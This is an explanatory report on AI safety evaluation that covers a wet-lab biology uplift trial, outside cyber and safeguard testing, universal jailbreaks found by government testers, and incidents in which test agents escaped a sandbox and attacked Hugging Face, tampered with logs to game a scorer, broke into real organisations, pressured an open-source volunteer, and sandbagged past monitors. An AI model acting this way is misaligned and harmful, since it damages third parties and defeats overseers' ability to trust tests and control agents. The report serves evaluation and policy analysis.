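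Hardly anyone expected this. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Would finish with models | Would finish without |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 16% | 8% |
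| Virologists (median) | 40% | 30% |
| All forecasters (median) | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but there were only 17 virologists, so the comparison between groups is uncertain. They overestimated how well novices would do in general, not only how much AI would help. If the median forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 novices with models would have finished, instead of four.

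### Four finishers against five

Success rates of 5.2% with a model and 6.6% without don't show that models made people slightly less successful, because too few people finished. If one more person with a model had finished and one fewer without, the totals would have been five with a model and four without, and the model group would have been about 23% more successful.

More importantly, the trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate, the effect the researchers were looking for. If models really double the rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, the most likely outcome is about ten finishers with models and five without. The standard test on those numbers gives a P value of about 0.14, well above the usual limit of 0.05, so the researchers would have had to report no significant difference. With five finishers in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant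 result.

Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the tasks. They had planned for about 19% of people to finish without models and 40% with them, and 75 people in each group would have been plenty to detect a difference that large. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. A trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% completion rate.

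The trial makes a fivefold uplift from the models of mid-2025 hard to believe, but a doubling is still plausible. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, about 17% of people with models would finish.

The result is still valuable because it came as a surprise. The METR essay argues that the trial gave researchers a baseline for what novices can do, which had been a major point of disagreement. Without a baseline, a finding that novices can do something with a model doesn't show how much the model helped. Transformer, for example, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding from internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. But in Active Site's trial, more than half of the people without a model kept human cells alive, which experts had expected to be difficult.

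### Whether the 2025 result still holds

Developers have since replaced every model in the trial, so its result provides little direct evidence about the models of late 2026. Whether it is relevant to them at all depends on why the 2025 models failed to help. Better advice might change little if the obstacle was participants' lack of manual skill, but it could remove the obstacle if the 2025 models gave bad advice.

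*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) is a joint SecureBio and RAND project by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth researcher. They looked for the answer in the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models, concentrating on the DNA task, which begins with a choice that people can make entirely at a computer.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who had access to models and asked for materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. This suggested that most of them failed because of poor hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had asked for several options at once and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people used the wrong pieces of DNA and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%, not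 21% (12 of 56).

The models had often given wrong advice about this choice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift.

If all 60 people had made the right choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. The figure of 25 is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Success in the whole sequence would also rise by less than success in the DNA task, since only 18% of the model group managed to produce the virus.

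Bad advice also can't explain why the internet group did badly, since they had no model. In that group, 18% completed the DNA task, about the same as in the group with models. The errors may explain why models gave no advantage, but the work was hard for everyone. SecureBio has some interest in the question too, since its staff helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, and such tests are less useful if exam scores correlate poorly with laboratory results. Active Site's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, which was consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

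The forecasters expected much less change than Rodriguez and colleagues do. After they learned the result, their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had greatly overestimated the models the first time and may now have overcorrected.

Active Site's trial appears to be the latest completed laboratory comparison with published results. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Until someone publishes results from a newer trial, it is wrong to cite the 2025 result as proof that current models are harmless or to assume from higher exam scores that they now help people do laboratory work.

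### Novices or trained people

The trial tested novices, who some critics think were the wrong people to study. The argument for studying them is that they far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass deaths if they could. A country with 100 million adults would have about 100 such people, but an average of only 0.1 among its 100,000 trained biologists. If a model gave ordinary people the skills of a biologist, the number of capable attackers would rise from almost none to about 100.

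That argument assumes the model can get novices through the whole task. Doubling a novice's near-zero chance of success still leaves it near zero. In the example above, the two groups would be equally dangerous if each trained person were a thousand times more likely to succeed than each novice, which is quite possible when the task involves years of skilled work.

Trained people should also benefit sooner than novices. They know what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and may need help with only one or two steps. Past attackers were often trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letter attacks to a senior government biodefence researcher. If regulators wait to act until a novice succeeds with a model's help, trained people may already have had the same help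 for some time.

Some evidence suggests that people with more biology training gain more from a model, but all of it comes from written tasks. In 2024 OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to plan answers to hazardous biology questions, with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old. Active Site's trial found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from models in the cell task, but it was unlikely to detect such a difference because it excluded everyone with real laboratory experience.

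No comparable laboratory trial of experts has been published, and the METR essay explains why one would be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and experts differ from each other far more than novices do. Researchers could control for these differences by having each expert do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with a model and one without. They could then measure time saved as well as success, because many experts would finish either way.

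Trained people are better test subjects than novices for an early warning. Novice trials are still necessary for estimating how many people could become dangerous, but a threshold based on novices alone would probably trigger a warning too late.

### From the laboratory to harm

Even if a model clearly helped people in the laboratory, that would not prove it could help them make a biological weapon. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory, the materials and a harmless virus that is easier to make than a dangerous one. They did the tasks separately and never had to combine them. An attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention, and DNA suppliers that screen their orders might stop the attempt early.

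Other differences make a real attacker more capable than the participants. The students worked for eight weeks, received hourly pay and a bonus, and could not ask other people for help. Someone determined to cause harm might spend years on the work, join with others, or ask a specialist for help under a false pretext. An attacker would also have time to learn to use the model well, whereas 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to one.

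Nobody can use measurements to add up these differences, so estimates of the final risk are opinions. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

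The forecasters also considered a hypothetical trial in which 25% of people finished with models and 5% without. Given this result, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success thus roughly doubled their estimate, which suggests they thought other obstacles would still stop most attackers. These estimates show how informed people would interpret such a result, but they can't replace evidence about attackers, and the event is too rare to check them against experience.

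### A trial that could settle it

A larger version of Active Site's trial, using the models of late 2026, could settle the dispute over the first three claims. It would need both novices and people with a year or two of laboratory training. Researchers would randomly assign participants within each group to work with or without a model, and every model would have its safeguards switched off, as in 2025.

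More people would have to be able to finish the tasks, because a trial would then need far fewer participants to detect a model's effect. If 30% of the control group finish, fewer than 40 people in each group are enough for a good chance of detecting a doubling, compared with at least 250 when only 6.6% finish. With 150 in each group, the trial could detect a rise from 30% to 45%. Longer sessions or a few more weeks might let more people finish. But Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against making the tasks too easy, since a model can't help much with a task that nearly everyone can do without one.

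Participants should also get training in using the models, so that a poor result can't be blamed on inexperience with them. The researchers would decide in advance how large an effect counts as dangerous. If people with biology training gained a great deal and novices did not, that would support the argument that novice trials give the warning too late. If neither group gained much, and the interval ruled out even a 50% improvement, high exam scores would be a poor guide to the danger from that generation of models. A large gain for novices would make the 2025 result obsolete.

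Money is not the main obstacle. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and the METR essay estimates that one widely used set of biology exam questions cost $2.9 million. Adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are there. What is scarce is people who can organise such a study, which took four of them more than a year. (The essay is partly a recruitment notice for Active Site, but the figures support its point.)

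The result would also soon be out of date. Developers released four frontier models while Active Site's trial was under way. The METR essay therefore proposes a new trial about every six months, with quick exams in between, and accepts that a company may sometimes release a model before the next trial is finished. That is tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can strengthen its safeguards afterwards. If anyone can download the model, the trial has to finish before release, because the company can't withdraw the model afterwards.

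## Do outside testers find dangers and flaws that developers miss?

In 2024 the AI Security Institute said that independent tests could give a "fuller capability profile" than developers might find themselves, as well as a fuller picture of safeguards. The public cases since then support this well for safeguards, but much less for dangerous capabilities. In some of these cases, the tests also caused serious incidents. A non-profit ran the largest laboratory trial of AI help in biology, but running a good study doesn't in itself show that outside testers catch what developers miss.

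### Hacking ability

AISI tests models' hacking ability in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden information. In a cyber range, a simulated network, it has to carry out a whole attack, from exploring the network to taking control of it.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, but AISI's results mostly supported Anthropic. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish The Last Ones, a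 32-step attack on a simulated company that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Because the simulated company had no defenders and Mythos Preview was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

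An outside tester can also compare rival companies' models on the same tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives AISI's average success rates on expert challenges as 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap within the margin of error. (AISI first reported 73% for Mythos Preview, more than four points higher, which is another reason to ignore small gaps.) The tie is as consistent with both models being dangerous as with the sceptics' conclusion that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Neither company could easily have made this comparison, because competitors don't normally give each other versions with reduced safeguards.

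AISI's results on its ranges improved quickly during 2026.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
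| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The first version of Mythos Preview had failed to complete Cooling Tower, so a new version of the same model was enough to change the result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. In February 2026, AISI calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from the eight months it had estimated in November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so those tasks can no longer measure how good the newest models are.

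OpenAI itself disclosed the cybersecurity danger of GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model got a perfect score on one benchmark. Because the model might have already seen the answers, OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 more recent software flaws. During that test, the model found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

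The security firm Irregular also tested the model and described the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 100% on network attacks, up from 94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. Its score for evading detection hardly changed (52% against 51%), and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular's account was therefore slightly less alarming than the developer's.

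The most striking result came on 1 December. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a company network AISI built with no deliberately planted way in and a design that had passed a security review. Both models solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The model had its safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. AISI and Irregular may not disagree, since an unwatched network is easier to attack than a fully hardened one. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

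No outsider in these cases found a hacking ability that the developer had denied. Anthropic and OpenAI had each already called their model dangerous. A company also gains something from announcing that its model is powerful, so developers probably conceal such abilities less than they conceal flaws.

Outside capability tests add more when a government has no close relationship with the developer. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it was probably the most capable open model when it came out, but only about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A joint test by CAISI and AISI found that another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Officials could learn this without relying on either developer's claims.

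### Safeguards

Outsiders have a much better record of finding flaws in safeguards. In September 2025, NIST and the developers described work that CAISI and AISI had done with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user, and found weaknesses that could have let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate them on other sites. A demonstration attack worked about half the time. The problem was serious for users, though far less grave than a threat of mass casualties. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

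AISI had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since that May, on both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two met roughly once a week, so AISI could test a fix and report back while OpenAI was still working on it. Anthropic described similar work that September. Government testers found a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards rather than blocking that single attack.

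AISI reported in its Frontier AI Trends Report that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but that the time its experts needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems, so it is hard to say how long that improvement lasted.

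AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 help with every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reports that this took them six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked, so the public doesn't know whether the flaw was fixed.

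These cases are good evidence that outsiders add something, because the outside testers found flaws in safeguards that the developers had already built and presumably tested. It is less clear how much the testers' independence helped. OpenAI and Anthropic invited the institutes and gave them unusual access, and equally skilled employees given the same amount of time might have found some of the same flaws.

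### A dispute over GPT-6 Astra

A developer and an outsider disagree most clearly about how GPT-6 Astra behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI described the model as "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably acts as its users and developer want. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, monitors raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol, or about six and 13 flags per 10,000 tasks.

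On 28 September AISI published a very different finding. In its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI. (In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people's programs depend on.)

Both results can be true, because a model might behave better than its predecessor on ordinary programming tasks and worse in the situations AISI simulated. OpenAI's own data contained a hint of this, since Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, but fewer in total. OpenAI had also added a warning to its system card on 9 September that not seeing failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere.

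AISI's finding was still important because a customer who read only that the model was "better aligned" would not have expected a specific and potentially serious kind of misbehaviour to become more common. OpenAI had chosen tasks that resembled its own work, whereas AISI asked what the model might do to outsiders.

The system card also shows that developers sometimes publish bad news about their own models. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. Few outsiders could have discovered this, because it required access to the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's monitoring tools.

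### Reporting a flaw without an invitation

All these tests were arranged with the developer, which gives a chosen team access for a limited time, usually around a release, to look for the problems on the team's list. But many flaws are discovered only afterwards, when independent researchers or ordinary users run into them.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations. A team that tries 5,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of seeing it. In a million conversations with the public, the model will give that answer about ten times, but the people who see it may not recognise the danger or may have nobody to tell.

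Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI lags far behind software security in handling flaw reports from outside testers. They make three main proposals.

The first is legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. Companies' terms of use often forbid bypassing safeguards, so a researcher who investigates a flaw might lose an account or face a lawsuit. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but not people outside the company. Protection can't be unlimited, since a criminal could also claim to be doing research, so the paper combines it with rules of engagement that define what a researcher may do.

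The second proposal is a common report form. If every report identifies the system and version, describes the problem and its likely harm, and lets the developer reproduce it, staff can deal with the worst cases first. Such reports are particularly useful for AI because the same question may produce a harmful answer only some of the time.

The third is coordinated disclosure. In software security, someone who finds a flaw normally tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. AI models complicate this because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on several others. The paper calls for shared infrastructure to pass a report to everyone affected, though each extra recipient could leak the details before the repair is ready.

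Software security methods may not fully transfer to AI safeguards. A programmer can often fix a faulty line of code and show that the old attack fails, but a developer that trains a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave close variants working. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far these methods could help. The stakes have risen since then. In June 2026, a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 was followed by a government order suspending access to the model.

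### When the test does the damage

The worst AI incidents of 2026 happened during tests, and no scheduled outside test uncovered the first of them. In July, OpenAI was running models through ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, when they broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main part of the attack began on 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it announced this a day later.

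OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they found about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, though earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board.

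METR and Redwood also found that the agents could already produce answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make it accept those answers as legitimate. The agents tampered with records of their own actions for the same reason. This finding corrected the usual explanation, given in Bailey (2026), *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, that the agents were looking for the answers. The corrected explanation is worse for anyone who relies on test scores, because keeping the answers secret would not have solved the problem.

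The outsiders contributed substantially, but their work depended on OpenAI. The company provided about 1,300 transcripts and limited the review to one week, although activity leading up to the breach had begun in May. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins. In the most serious case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

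Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left them connected. Neither company noticed for months. Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for an internal research model that stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on.

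A government tester, AISI, then had the same kind of accident. Its highest-risk cyber tests stopped after agents acted against real people in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

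| | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agents reached the internet | They broke out | Someone left access open by mistake | AISI allowed it |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, the victim | Anthropic, checking old records | AISI's security team |
| Real organisations broken into | Hugging Face and several other services | Three | None known |

About 8% of AISI's runs went wrong, as did about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. The two rates are not comparable because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task was impossible without breaking the rules, and it counted attempts as well as successful break-ins. AISI's result is evidence that the models can do this under bad conditions, but it doesn't measure how often they do it in normal use. AISI said it had never before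 seen such clear risks from autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting, so the outside test did reveal something new, though partly by accident.

The conditions that make tests like these informative also make them risky. Testers use the strongest models, often before release, switch off safeguards, and set difficult goals. If a test network is poorly isolated, the public is exposed to a more dangerous version of the model than any customer would get. Hiring more testers creates more places where this can happen and more chances for one organisation to assume that another has checked the network.

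The obvious remedies are to deny internet access unless a test needs it, watch agents as they work, and check that the task can be solved honestly. AISI is introducing all three. Each has a drawback. Real attackers have the internet, for example, so a model cut off from it may look less capable than it is. But AISI found the unusual traffic through general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. Better monitoring can fix this failure of ordinary care without making the test less realistic.

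Developers had the same failures with worse results, so these incidents are not a good reason to leave testing to them. The incidents do suggest that anyone who tests a dangerous model should first have to prove that they can contain it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the Trump administration finalised its own voluntary tests of models' hacking ability days after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures. At the time, a White House official gave no details of how the government would measure or report the results.

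### How much of this was new

Much outside testing has only confirmed what developers already knew, which weakens the case for it. AISI agreed with Anthropic that Mythos Preview was a big advance, and Irregular and OpenAI agreed that Astra was a better hacker than Sol. Anthropic found its three break-ins without an independent investigator. Outside confirmation doesn't show that a developer missed anything, but it is useful when people suspect a company of exaggerating, as they did with Mythos, because the company can't settle that argument by repeating its claims.

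Most outside tests produce no public results, so it is hard to judge what they find. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST says the agreements behind this work drive "voluntary product improvements", but it doesn't name any in the announcement. It is therefore unclear whether CAISI's evaluations prevented several disasters or only repeated the companies' own tests.

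The published cases are also probably unrepresentative. Testers have more reason to publicise a surprising flaw than a test that found nothing, which makes outside testing look more useful than it is. Developers look less careful than they are, because they may never mention flaws they fixed before outsiders tested the model.

### Records that would settle it

Better records could correct both distortions. Before each outside test, the developer would give a third party a sealed list of the flaws it already knew about and the scores it expected. Afterwards, the record would show:

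- what the outsider found, and how serious it was on a scale both sides had agreed;
- whether it was on the developer's list;
- how many hours of expert work it took;
- when the developer fixed it, and whether the fix survived a second test.

The last item would have exposed the gap in the GPT-5.5 case, where AISI could not check the final version.

If a developer and outside testers search for flaws independently, their lists can be compared to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose the developer finds 30 flaws and the outsiders find 20, of which 12 are also on the developer's list. The outsiders have added eight, bringing the total found to 38. The developer found 12 of the outsiders' 20, or 60%. If it found 60% of all flaws, there are about 50 in total, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

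Those eight new flaws would still not prove that outsiders are a better investment than more staff. A company could test this by giving an internal team the same access and hours as the outsiders and comparing how many new flaws each team found.

Incidents need similar records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. Old test records are also worth searching. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 of them for similar behaviour after its own incident.

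Much of this could be public without helping an attacker. For each evaluation, CAISI could publish whether it found a serious problem, whether the developer already knew about it, and whether a later test confirmed the fix, without naming the model or describing the flaw.

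## How much does a passed test prove?

If CAISI published such a record, many entries would show that testers had found nothing serious. Such a result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that breaks into a simulated network clearly has that ability, but when a model fails, the testers know only that it did not succeed with their instructions, tools and time limit. Another team might succeed with the same model a week later. Testers also can't prove that a safeguard will always hold, however many refusals they record, though a single harmful answer proves that it can fail.

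Researchers broadly agree that passing a test does not prove a model lacks a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, says that results depend heavily on the exact questions and instructions, which makes it difficult to prove that a model cannot do something dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and calls a claim about a model's capabilities "really just a claim about a testing configuration" unless it comes with details of how those capabilities were elicited.

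AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI says this estimate applies to its own setup, with a fixed limit on computing, and to tasks that resemble its own. The figure means little without those conditions, though a minister would find it easier to quote "16 minutes" alone.

### How a dangerous model can pass

Weak elicitation is the best-measured cause of false reassurance. Testers usually limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may process per attempt, to save money. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, AISI raised its limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only at the higher limit. Attempts at that limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which a criminal could easily afford.

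The token limit can greatly change the headline figures. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take an expert roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take an expert roughly 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first, which are the ones that most worry governments. The limit also affects estimates of progress. AISI's figure of 4.7 months per doubling came from tests at 2.5 million tokens, and for models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million.

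More computing appears to help most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, such as hacking. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. A model that gives biology advice may therefore have less hidden ability than these results suggest. But a score that is still rising when the test stops is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

Better tools and extra training can also draw out more of a model's capabilities. Stelling and colleagues gave one company's framework half marks on this point because it listed several elicitation methods but never explained why they would match the efforts of a likely attacker. A modest effort may be enough to judge what an amateur could do with a model, but not what a foreign intelligence service could do.

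Lack of time makes weak elicitation worse. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said that it designs its tests and drafts its reports before it receives a model. But testers can't choose the best instructions and tools until they have used the model. So when a release is imminent, elicitation is likely to suffer more than other parts of testing.

Test results can mislead if the model saw the questions during training. Having seen them raises its score on a knowledge exam, so it looks more capable than it is. It can also look safer than it is on a test of refusals, because it may have learned to refuse those particular questions but still answer the same request when it is worded differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers neither track nor disclose whether their training data included test questions. Some testers keep their questions private for this reason,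 and Kaur wants independent bodies to hold sets of questions that developers never see.

A test may also measure something other than what its name suggests. AISI built its Cooling Tower range to test attacks on industrial control systems. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview failed it, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial ones.

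The gap between tests and real use also exists for harmless products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, after being trained to sound warm. Their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. Kaur compared the requests in two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 messages from real users and found the benchmark requests more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. Some difference is expected, since the benchmarks are supposed to resemble attacks and most users aren't attackers. There is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

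Many benchmarks also have weak methods. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed based their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulations or social standards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the rest could not easily tell whether one model had outscored another by chance.

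A correct test result can go out of date because of new tools or further training. Falling token prices can also make it out of date, even if nobody has changed the model, because attackers will be able to afford attempts that were too expensive at the time of the test.

### When a high score overstates the danger

A success proves that a model has an ability only if the success was genuine. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate how long a programming task could be before GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell to 50%. Using more than 100 tasks, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way (METR, 2026). According to R&D World, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

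| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Length of task the model completes half the time |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work, yet the longest tasks in the test take a person about a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Quoting the highest would greatly exaggerate what the test showed about the model's programming ability. Discounting the score is not reassuring, though, because a model that cheats this often is a problem in itself.

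AISI checks for cheating by reading the records of each test before it publishes a result. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, as far as AISI knows, cheating has not inflated any of its published results. It also warns that checking slows the work down and that testers under pressure may not have time for it.

High scores can mislead even when the model is honest. Testers who practise on the same tasks they later use for scoring will overestimate the model's ability, so AISI keeps the two sets separate. Test conditions are also usually easier than real ones. AISI's early cyber ranges had no defenders, and in the largest laboratory trial of novices in biology, models that had beaten experts in exams made no clear difference to the novices' performance.

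### No failures in 300 attempts

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer from a model, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make such a run even less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. (As a shortcut, divide three by the number of attempts.)

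A failure rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar attempts. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but this test can't show that. Ruling out rarer failures takes many more attempts, as Kaur's figures show.

| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all without a failure | Failures in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
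| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |

Whether 10,000 failures would matter depends on what they are. Even ten useful answers about a biological weapon could be disastrous, which is far worse than the embarrassment 10,000 rude replies would cause.

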